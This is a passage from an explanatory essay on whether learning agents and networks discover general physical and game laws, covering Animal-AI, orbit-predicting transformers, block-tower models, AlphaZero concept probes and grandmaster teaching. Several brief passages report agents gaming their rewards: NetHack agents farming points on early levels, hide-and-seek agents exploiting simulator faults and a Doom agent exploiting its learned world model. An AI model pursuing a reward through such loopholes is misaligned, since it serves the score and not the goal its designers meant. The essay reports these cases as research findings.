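| Hand-coded agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 73.6 |

The overall figures are not quite comparable because the children played a different mix of tasks, so the separate columns are more informative. On the grid, children did equally well whether or not they could see the ball, but the hand-coded agent fell from 58.0% to 3.9% when it could not see the ball, as expected of a program without memory.

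Dreamer 3, the best learned agent overall, showed the same pattern. It passed 70.4% of the grid controls, about as many as the children, but only 5.7% of the hidden versions. It had trained on all the controls and none of the hidden versions, so the gap could reflect unfamiliarity as well as a missing concept. Dreamer 1 is a fairer comparison because it had trained on neither, and its success rate still fell from 44.2% on the controls to 3.7% on the hidden versions.

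Forgetting where the ball went cannot fully explain Dreamer 3's failures. An agent that always entered a hole at random would find the ball 25% of the time with four holes and 8% of the time with twelve. Dreamer 3 did worse, so it must often have failed to enter any hole.

In the rolling-ball task, Dreamer 3 passed 21.4% of the hidden versions, far more than the random agents. This doesn't show that it has object permanence, because the hand-coded agent, which has none, passed 48.6%. An agent that keeps moving around walls will come across the ball fairly often.

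### What the Animal-AI result leaves open

Most of these agents performed poorly. Four of the five PPO agents and four of the five Dreamer agents passed fewer than 40% of the basic tasks. Dreamer 3 passed 18.3%, about half as many as the random agents, although it had trained on every basic task. Dreamer 1, which trained only on the basic tasks, passed 80.5%, so Dreamer 3's later training probably overwrote what it had learned earlier.

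Training was also short, at 2 to 10 million steps, compared with 200 million frames for each Atari agent. The children had watched an introductory video, could repeat a practice round as often as they liked, and had at least four years of experience with real objects. Their average pass rate rose from 67.9% at age four to 86.0% at age seven, although only three children were seven.

The study therefore does not provide an example of a highly capable agent that lacks one abstraction, though KataGo may be one. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training and settings they used. Dreamer 4's results suggest that adding some hidden-ball tasks to the training was not enough to solve the problem, but they do not show whether a hundred times as much practice would have been enough.

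### Written rules and learning in NetHack

The hand-coded agent did well with a few written rules. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a much harder test of whether such rules can compete in a complicated world. The player has to survive monsters, traps and hunger, reach the bottom of a dungeon that is different in every game, find an amulet and carry it back to the surface.

The NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition, was open to both hand-written and learned programs. Its organisers reported that the hand-written programs scored far higher and that no entry came close to winning the game. A programmer who knows NetHack can write a rule that a hungry character should eat, but a learner has to discover this from changes in its score that come long after the hunger began.

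The score also encouraged the wrong behaviour. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so developers usually train agents on the game's points, which are earned by killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that many high-scoring agents in the challenge stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Like the agents that punched monkeys in Kangaroo, they learned to do what earned points. The contest shows that expert knowledge helped more than the learning methods of 2021, but it is a poor test of whether agents can find the rules of a dungeon, since they could score well without exploring most of it.

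### Models that master one physical task

A fairer test needs a learner that is clearly good at its training task. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-VL, a general model that accepts pictures and text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on pictures of small block towers.

In one task, the top block of a tower had slipped to the left or right, and the model had to give the distance that would bring it back to the centre. In another, the loose block lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model had to give the sideways distance to the centre. The model produced 16 answers for each picture and earned up to 20 points for each answer, with more points the closer it was to the correct distance.

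A model trained on top blocks averaged 19.999 points on new pictures of top blocks and −0.15 on blocks on the floor. A model trained on floor blocks averaged 19.998 on floor blocks and 0.04 on top blocks. Both tasks require judging how far a block is from the middle, though the floor blocks are further away and the right answers are larger. Each model had evidently learned something that worked only for the kind of picture it was trained on. This result comes much closer than the Animal-AI results to showing a capable learner that lacks the general rule.

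The failure was partial. A model trained to judge whether a tower would stand averaged 10.6 points at moving the top block, which used the same pictures. Using probes, the team could also easily read a tower's stability from the models' internal activity, but the models did not reliably use this information when the task changed.

The researchers had expected learning by trial and error to produce more general physical intuition than learning from correct answers. To check, they trained a second group of models on correct answers, and found no clear difference. Both groups scored near the maximum on the task they were trained on, and neither generalised reliably. The failure to generalise therefore probably comes from something the two methods share, such as training on a single task with a fixed camera. The trial and error was also very limited, since the model saw one picture, gave one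 answer and received a numerical score, without ever watching a tower fall.

Current robot models do badly even on a simple test of object permanence. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) simulated two upside-down mugs suspended above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The mugs then dropped, hiding the ball, and the robot had to lift the mug covering it. Five general robot models succeeded in 0% to 0.3% of 1,000 scenes. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to use earlier observations.

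But a robot with no memory would succeed half the time if it always lifted one of the mugs. The scores are so low that the models must usually have failed to lift either mug properly. Even when the only difficulty was clutter around the target, the best model picked up the target in just 18% of scenes. A hand-built planner succeeded every time, but it had information that the robot models lacked, and the team had kept only scenes that the planner could solve. All five models had trained on the same collection of robot recordings, so they are also weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do.

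### Did a network that predicts orbits find gravity?

The experiment closest to a direct test of finding a physical law involved no reinforcement learning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network only to predict planets' next positions, with no actions or rewards. The experiment is still relevant because many reinforcement learning agents, including Dreamer, learn partly by predicting, and because the correct law, Newton's law of gravitation, has been known for more than three hundred years.

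Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law applies to far more than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had made the same step from Kepler to Newton.

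The experiment tested this by giving the network a new task with very few examples. Anyone who knows Newton's law can work out all the forces in a solar system from a handful of them, because the law determines the rest. How a learner fills in the missing values therefore shows what it assumes about the world.

1. The team simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.
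2. They trained the network further on the forces acting on planets in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, and many of the arrows did not point towards the sun.
3. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems.
4. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out which law best described the network's answers. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems.

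The search found a different formula for each of the five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). As a control, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that averages the most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search did not cause the earlier failures.

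Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law. The odd formulas show that no simple law describes the network's answers, not that it calculates a cosine of a cosine. A search that has to return some formula will return nonsense when no simple law fits.

The control also had an advantage. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which the network couldn't infer from positions alone, because a light planet follows practically the same path around a heavy star as a somewhat heavier one would. The team partly made up for this by training the network on two true force values from every test system, from which it could in principle have worked out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses. The search then returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which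 is simpler but still wrong, so the missing masses don't explain the whole failure.

The board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal moves. When the team further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so it had learned only as much about the board as it needed to suggest legal moves.

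The team ran a small test on three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's 450 positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had been trained on a great deal of physics text, so their difficulty was in recognising that the law of gravitation applied. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

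### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which began as random numbers. The network therefore had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a simple probe to read coordinates from the trained codes, they got an *R*² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances, let alone their squares.

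Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up as the network made new predictions from its earlier ones, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network less sensitive to its own errors, and it predicted better than networks that used bins.

With these two changes, the network learned something orderly, but closer to Kepler's account than to Newton's. When the network received 100 earlier positions as input, probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

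The reason for choosing two is that Newton's laws allow one to work out the next position from the last two. For a short time step Δ*t*,

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long path, so to predict well it has to work out *a* or something equivalent.

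Liu and colleagues describe these changes as minimal assumptions, which is true in that they don't include the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But limiting the network's view to two positions supplied a large part of Newton's insight, that the forces acting now determine what happens next. The task was also easier than the original, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every simulated system and the network never had to work out a mass.

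The network given more earlier positions made better long-range predictions, because the extra positions help to average out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipses, much as training on Pong favoured following the opponent's paddle.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Liu argues that a learner can have a good model of the world without having Newton's, just as people can predict where a ball will land without solving equations. For researchers who do want a model to learn Newton's law, he suggests, among other things, training it on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws cover both elliptical orbits and chaotic motion, while fitting ellipses is useless for the latter. This would make the general law worth learning, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The paper also speculates that only a model based on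 forces could cope with situations radically unlike its training, but the experiments did not test this. They also relied on probes, which only work if the researcher already knows which quantity to look for.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long view and tried to guide the network in other ways. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its rotation around the star that stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). When the team instead used an extra quantity that does not stay constant, the average error rose to 2.02. These averages seem to favour angular momentum, but results varied so much between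 runs that it gave the lower error in only three of the five direct comparisons.

Networks that made better forecasts did not reliably predict forces better. Christou and colleagues gave their networks 25 force values per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions agreed with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The plain network scored 0.34, and the best of nine versions scored 0.54. That version used positions relative to the star and had an additional task about how its internal activity should change as a planet moves. Its score came from one training run, and direction is the easy part of the law because the force always points at the star.

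### Learning physics from objects

Some networks do pass tests of physical understanding. Babies tend to look longer at impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists take this as a sign that the babies expected something else. PLATO, a network that Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, learned to predict what would happen next in simple videos. Its prediction errors were larger for impossible events, such as an object disappearing or passing through something solid, than for possible ones.

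PLATO received each scene already divided into separate objects, and comparable networks without this division did much worse. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) therefore lists it among the models that have object permanence built in or are trained for it. Knowing that an object persists depends in large part on knowing which parts of a picture belong to it. So PLATO is evidence that a network can learn simple physical rules when it is given the objects they apply to, but not that it would find those objects by itself. The Schema Network had the same kind of help with Breakout.

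Models may be able to learn some laws without having the scene divided in advance. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models trained only to predict pixels, with no separate reward or penalty for physical accuracy, and found that they reproduced physical laws to varying degrees. Like PLATO and the orbit networks, these models make predictions but do not choose actions.

### Agents that found what the designers had missed

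Reinforcement learners have also discovered regularities in simulated physics that the simulation's builders did not know about. The best-known case is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020, in which two teams of agents played in an arena with boxes, ramps and movable walls. Dharna and colleagues retell how the game developed.

At first the arena had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. After the researchers enclosed the arena, the hiders learned to block the entrances to a room with boxes, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb in.

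The agents then began to use faults in the simulation. An agent could push itself along even when it was not on the ground, so seekers climbed onto a box and rode it across the arena to look over the hiders' walls. Hiders found that they could push a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

In a later case, Batra and colleagues searched for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk. Such simulations normally stop when the figure falls over, but the team removed this rule. They assumed that the humanoid couldn't move forward with neither foot touching the ground, but it dropped to the floor and slid forward on its hips, with its feet in the air almost the whole time.

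These discoveries count against the idea that reward teaches only habits copied from people or built in by designers, because the agents found real regularities that worked repeatedly and that no human had pointed out. They also fit the argument of *Reward is enough*, since an agent that could ride a box won more games. But the experiments don't show how general the agents' knowledge was. A seeker might have learned that it can still push when it is off the ground, which would help it with any object it could stand on, or only that a particular sequence of movements with a box leads to a win. Testing this would require new objects and a changed arena, as in the altered Atari games.

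If an agent learns a law that holds only in its simulation, the law will harm its performance elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues give an example from the shooting game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to imitate the game and then trained an agent entirely inside that imitation. In early experiments, the agent discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing. This worked reliably in the imitation, but the rule didn't hold in the real game.

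## Human concepts inside chess networks, and new ones taught to grandmasters

Researchers can use Stockfish 8's handwritten code for concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) to label a hundred thousand positions automatically, then look for the same information inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied any concept they find there from human games.

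In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to search the network for Stockfish's concepts and 116 others that they programmed themselves. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

### How a probe reads "in check"

AlphaZero's chess network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer outputs 16,384 numbers. The team took four steps to find out whether a layer contains the concept "the player to move is in check".

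1. They collected positions from human games, half with a check and half without, and labelled them 1 and 0.
2. They ran each position through the network, which they left unchanged, and recorded the layer's numbers, **z**.
3. They fitted a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that σ(**w**·**z** + *b*) came as close as possible to the label. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty on the weights drove most of them to zero, so the probe could use only a small part of the layer.
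4. They tested the probe on new positions, with a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for getting every position right.

Suppose only two weights remain nonzero, 2 and −1, and *b* is −1. If the two matching numbers in the layer are 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and σ(4) is 0.98, so the probe predicts "check". If they are 0 and 1, the sum is −2 and σ gives 0.12, so the probe predicts "no check". For concepts that vary by degree, such as mobility, the probe leaves out σ and the score is *R*², where 1 means perfect prediction.

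The probe has to be this simple because the network's input already contains everything about the position. A more powerful probe could compute whether the king is in check directly from that information, and we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success. The team also ran the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. If a probe succeeds only on the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read.

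A network may not use a concept that a probe can read from it, as sometimes happened with a tower's stability in the block-tower models. The probe may also have found something that only accompanies the concept. The longer first version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), explains why it is hard to settle these questions by changing the position. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an attacking rook. Moving the queen away removes the concept "the queen can be captured", but it also puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. Researchers can change the network's internal numbers instead, but this may produce a combination that never occurs in play, and then the output may be meaningless.

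### What AlphaZero learned, and in what order

The network trained for a million steps. The probes scored poorly for many concepts until about step 32,000, and then their scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climbed through the first ten layers and then levelled off. A probe on the tenth layer of a network trained for 64,000 steps could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *R*² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

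Some concepts followed other patterns. An opponent's threat of immediate checkmate became steadily easier to read all the way through the network. Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder later, perhaps because the network had discarded the information after using it or had stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

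The probes' largest errors included 12 in which the probe for Stockfish's overall score favoured White far more than Stockfish did. In all 12 positions, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The network had apparently learned a version of the concept that suited its own search.

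To test how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement, the team tried to predict the value network's output from them. They first used only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation were close to the values in beginners' books, where a queen counts for nine pawns. When the team used broader concepts, material mattered early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. These results are still correlations, but they relate the concepts to the network's output as well as its internal representations.

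Before he had seen these results, Kramnik reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. That version misjudged attacks on the king, and the version from step 64,000 beat it 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss.

A human beginner also learns what the pieces are worth before learning about king safety. But AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became common only over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then discarded most of them. The team measured this variety in bits. AlphaZero's figure fell from 4.32, equivalent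 to 20 equally likely moves, to 2.86, equivalent to about seven. The human figure rose from 0.33 to 1.87, or from little more than one move to between three and four. The comparison is uneven, since the human records come mostly from strong players and AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

Separate training runs also produced networks with different preferences. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and two others gave the second reply nearly as much. A trained network's strong preference can therefore be due to chance in its training.

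These findings support the argument in *Reward is enough* that an agent will acquire the abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment. AlphaZero learned only from the results of its games, and it came to value a queen about as highly as people do. But piece values and king safety are rules of thumb for typical positions, so finding them in a network is no reason to expect correct play in unusual positions, such as the parity ending that Zhou and Riis composed for Leela.

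### Turning a concept up

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlphaZero uses such concepts. They took chess puzzles that experts had grouped by theme, with 100 positions per theme. For each theme, they found a direction in a layer's activity, which is a list of weights like a probe's. They then shifted the activity slightly in that direction and checked whether AlphaZero's network chose the correct move more often.

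It did, and the gain was largest for the directions that had best separated the theme from other positions. This suggests that the network uses these directions when it chooses a move.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of any chosen rating. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the parts that combine information from different squares, and measured how much the network's preference for a move changed. For knight forks that attack king and queen together, the heads that mattered were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700, in a network of eight layers. A concept found in one layer may therefore depend on a different layer when the settings change. Maia-3 learned from human games, so these results can't show what a network would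 discover through self-play.

### Shuffled pieces

Chess960 is ordinary chess with the back-row pieces shuffled, which makes opening theory useless, though controlling the centre is still a good idea. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to test a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without any search. Its developers, Ruoss and colleagues, had earlier found that it reached a grandmaster-level rating of about 2750 in standard chess but fell towards amateur level in Chess960. The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions, not from self-play, so its failures are only indirect evidence against reinforcement learning.

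The team probed the network for six strategic concepts, using puzzles from standard chess and 240 new positions that experts chose from high-level Chess960 games. The table gives the accuracy of the most successful kind of probe. Guessing would get about 50%.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
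| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. They describe the fall as 10–20%, but in this table it is between 4 and 11 percentage points, and the probes still do much better than chance. The fall could also have come from the probes, which had to carry over from one kind of chess to the other, or from the labelling, which different experts did for the two sets. The probes trained on Chess960 alone had only 40 examples of each concept to learn from, which could explain the lower scores in the last column.

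The second finding is that probes detect human concepts less accurately in the network's later layers. The best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in layers 2 to 5 of 18, but only 50–65% of the time by layer 15. The layers are stages in a single calculation, so this drop doesn't support the team's conclusion that the network becomes less human as it becomes stronger. A late layer has to evaluate a move, and it may no longer need to represent "knight outpost" separately. Threats, as scored by Stockfish, also became harder to detect in AlphaZero's later layers.

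The drop in playing strength is better evidence than either probe result. A network that had learned principles independent of the usual starting position should have kept more of its skill, as strong human players do. But the probes could still partly detect the concepts in Chess960, so the weakness may lie in how the network uses them to choose moves.

### Looking for concepts without names

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people don't have. They looked for a direction **v** in a layer's activity that could explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another.

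For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If the preferred line is better because of some concept, the network's activity should contain more of that concept along it. Writing **z**ₜ⁺ for the activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and **z**ₜ⁻ for the activity after *t* moves of an inferior one, the team looked for the **v** with the smallest total weight such that

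**v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

The inequality reverses for plans meant to prevent something. The team used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned near the end of its training.

Most of the directions this produces are useless because they fit only one position. The team therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions, with the final version's moves as the answers, and was then tested on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples the team reports, students learned far more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions,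 so part of the benefit may have come from the material being more instructive in general.

A second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In layer 19, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. A concept passed if the main directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number from human games, however many were used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. A concept that passes is probably rare in human games, but a grandmaster could still know it.

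### Four grandmasters

The team then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the strongest players in the world, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

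| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, that seemingly unimportant pawn move lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without it, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever, and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept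 to solving two of four.

The teaching failed with another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early to protect the king and count material, while AlphaZero weighs king safety and material more flexibly because nobody taught it such rules.

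The study had no control group, which is a bigger weakness than its small size. The grandmasters might have improved after studying any 12 difficult positions from AlphaZero's games, simply because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but they think players this strong are hard to prime because they look for unusual ideas anyway. They did include a control for the student networks, training some of them on random positions. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the puzzles were split between the sets at random.

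The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The team reports a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight concepts improved, and two got worse by at least one puzzle each, so a simple calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error implies.

The most demanding of the four tests set out at the start was to produce a statement of a law that others can check or learn. The grandmasters did better in positions they hadn't seen, so they had not just memorised moves. If the improvement came from the concepts, these results meet the weaker version of the test. But the grandmasters received no statement of a law from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts only roughly in words, and warn that their descriptions may miss part of the concepts.

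### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go professionals took part in a much larger, unplanned experiment when they began training with superhuman programs in 2017, after a free program like AlphaGo appeared. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professionals' moves had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in under two years, with larger gains among younger players.

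Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared Go players who could use the new program with others who were serving in the South Korean army and could not. Only those with access improved significantly, so better teaching or stronger competition is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group.

The players certainly copied moves from programs, and they may also have learned principles. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. A player can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work, and if researchers judge quality with a similar program, every copied move raises the player's score.

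In 2023, Shin and colleagues argued that Go players were doing more than copying the programs. They found that players had begun to make more novel moves, and that greater novelty went with better decisions. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), their view is that the programs improve human reasoning as well as supplying innovations to copy. The link with novelty is evidence against pure imitation of earlier human games. It is weaker evidence against imitation of the program, since a move can be new to human play and still be copied from the program.

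A better test would use only late-game positions that no player could have prepared, and check whether players with access to the program improved there too. Asking them why they chose their moves would also help. Until somebody does this, the Go results are good evidence that people can learn from these programs, but we can't infer much about what they learn. There is even less evidence outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) describes games as still a rare example of machines' discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

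### Putting an engine's ideas into words

General-purpose language models may be able to supply the missing statements. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight such models explain why an engine prefers one move to another. Each explanation consists of motifs, yes-or-no properties of a position written as short programs that anyone can run on a new position.

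For each of 100 chess positions, Stockfish 18 played on from the best move and from a weaker one. A good motif should be true of positions that follow the best move and false of those that follow the weaker one. It should also be false if the player starts with the best move but later throws the advantage away. This last condition catches motifs that depend on irrelevant details. The score is the lowest of the three success rates, measured on positions the model hasn't seen.

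When the team simply asked for motifs, the models did very badly, with Claude Fable 5 averaging 0.031. One of its motifs was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the examples but had nothing to do with why the move was good. The team then used a method called BinProp, in which the model proposes one motif at a time and a program tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. BinProp keeps a motif if it is more common in the winning positions and doesn't largely repeat an earlier one. To explain a particular move, it picks the motifs from this set that best fit the move. This raised Fable 5's score to 0.296, the highest of the eight models.

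A score of 0.296 is still low. A program that answered yes or no at random for each position would average about 0.35, because the scoring takes the worst of three results on eight positions each. Real motifs can score even lower because they tend to give the same answer in similar positions, and so get a whole group wrong. The scores do seem to measure something useful, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which line of play was better. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes 50%.

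Players already know most of the motifs, such as having more material, a pair of bishops or a dangerous passed pawn. Others are more unusual. One from Claude Opus 5 applies when the opponent's pieces are stuck defending against passed pawns, and one from GLM-5.2 counts material only in a block of squares around the centre. The models' training data includes a great deal of writing about chess, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the engine and how much from books.

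Press and Golubev also compared BinProp with an older method that bases its commentary on concepts probed from Leela's network. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, that method scored 0.051. Knowing which human concepts are active inside a network was evidently not enough to explain its moves in a way that applied to new positions. However, BinProp does not use the engine's internals, so its motifs may describe good positions correctly without matching how the engine chooses its moves.

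The method also worked in Go, with KataGo as the judge. Fable 5's score rose from 0.159 to 0.314. One motif, from GPT-5.6 Sol, compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. A rule like this, written as code, can count the liberties of a large ring of stones as accurately as those of any other group. KataGo's evaluation often fails to do this.

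## Looking ahead: whether networks learn to plan

AlphaZero-style programs use tree search to examine future moves, but their networks also choose good moves without it. One version of Leela's policy network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays its top-ranked move without search. It may do this only by recognising patterns. A knight fork, for example, has a typical shape, and a network could learn to favour that shape without representing anything that happens afterwards. Alternatively, the network may have learned a general procedure that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. The difference matters most in positions unlike those in the training data, where such a procedure could still work even if no familiar pattern fits.

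Probes alone can't settle this, so researchers also intervene on the network's activity.

### Copying activity from one board to another

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity on one chess position into its activity on another. Leela's network suits this method because it is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares in each of its 15 layers.

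In one of the team's puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. The team took four steps to test whether the network uses information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

1. They made a second version of the board with one small change, such as a missing piece, after which the knight move was no longer best.
2. They ran the network on the changed board and saved its numbers.
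3. They ran it on the original board, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for h4 with the saved ones. The later layers then ran as usual.
4. They measured how far the probability of the knight move fell.

A large fall means that the replaced numbers contained something the network needed. The team repeated this for every square and layer.

The method only reveals look-ahead if the change to the board would hardly affect a simple pattern-matcher. Jenner and colleagues therefore used changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker version of the network. They filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles in a similar way, removing those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela failed, which left about 22,500.

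### The square of a move not yet played

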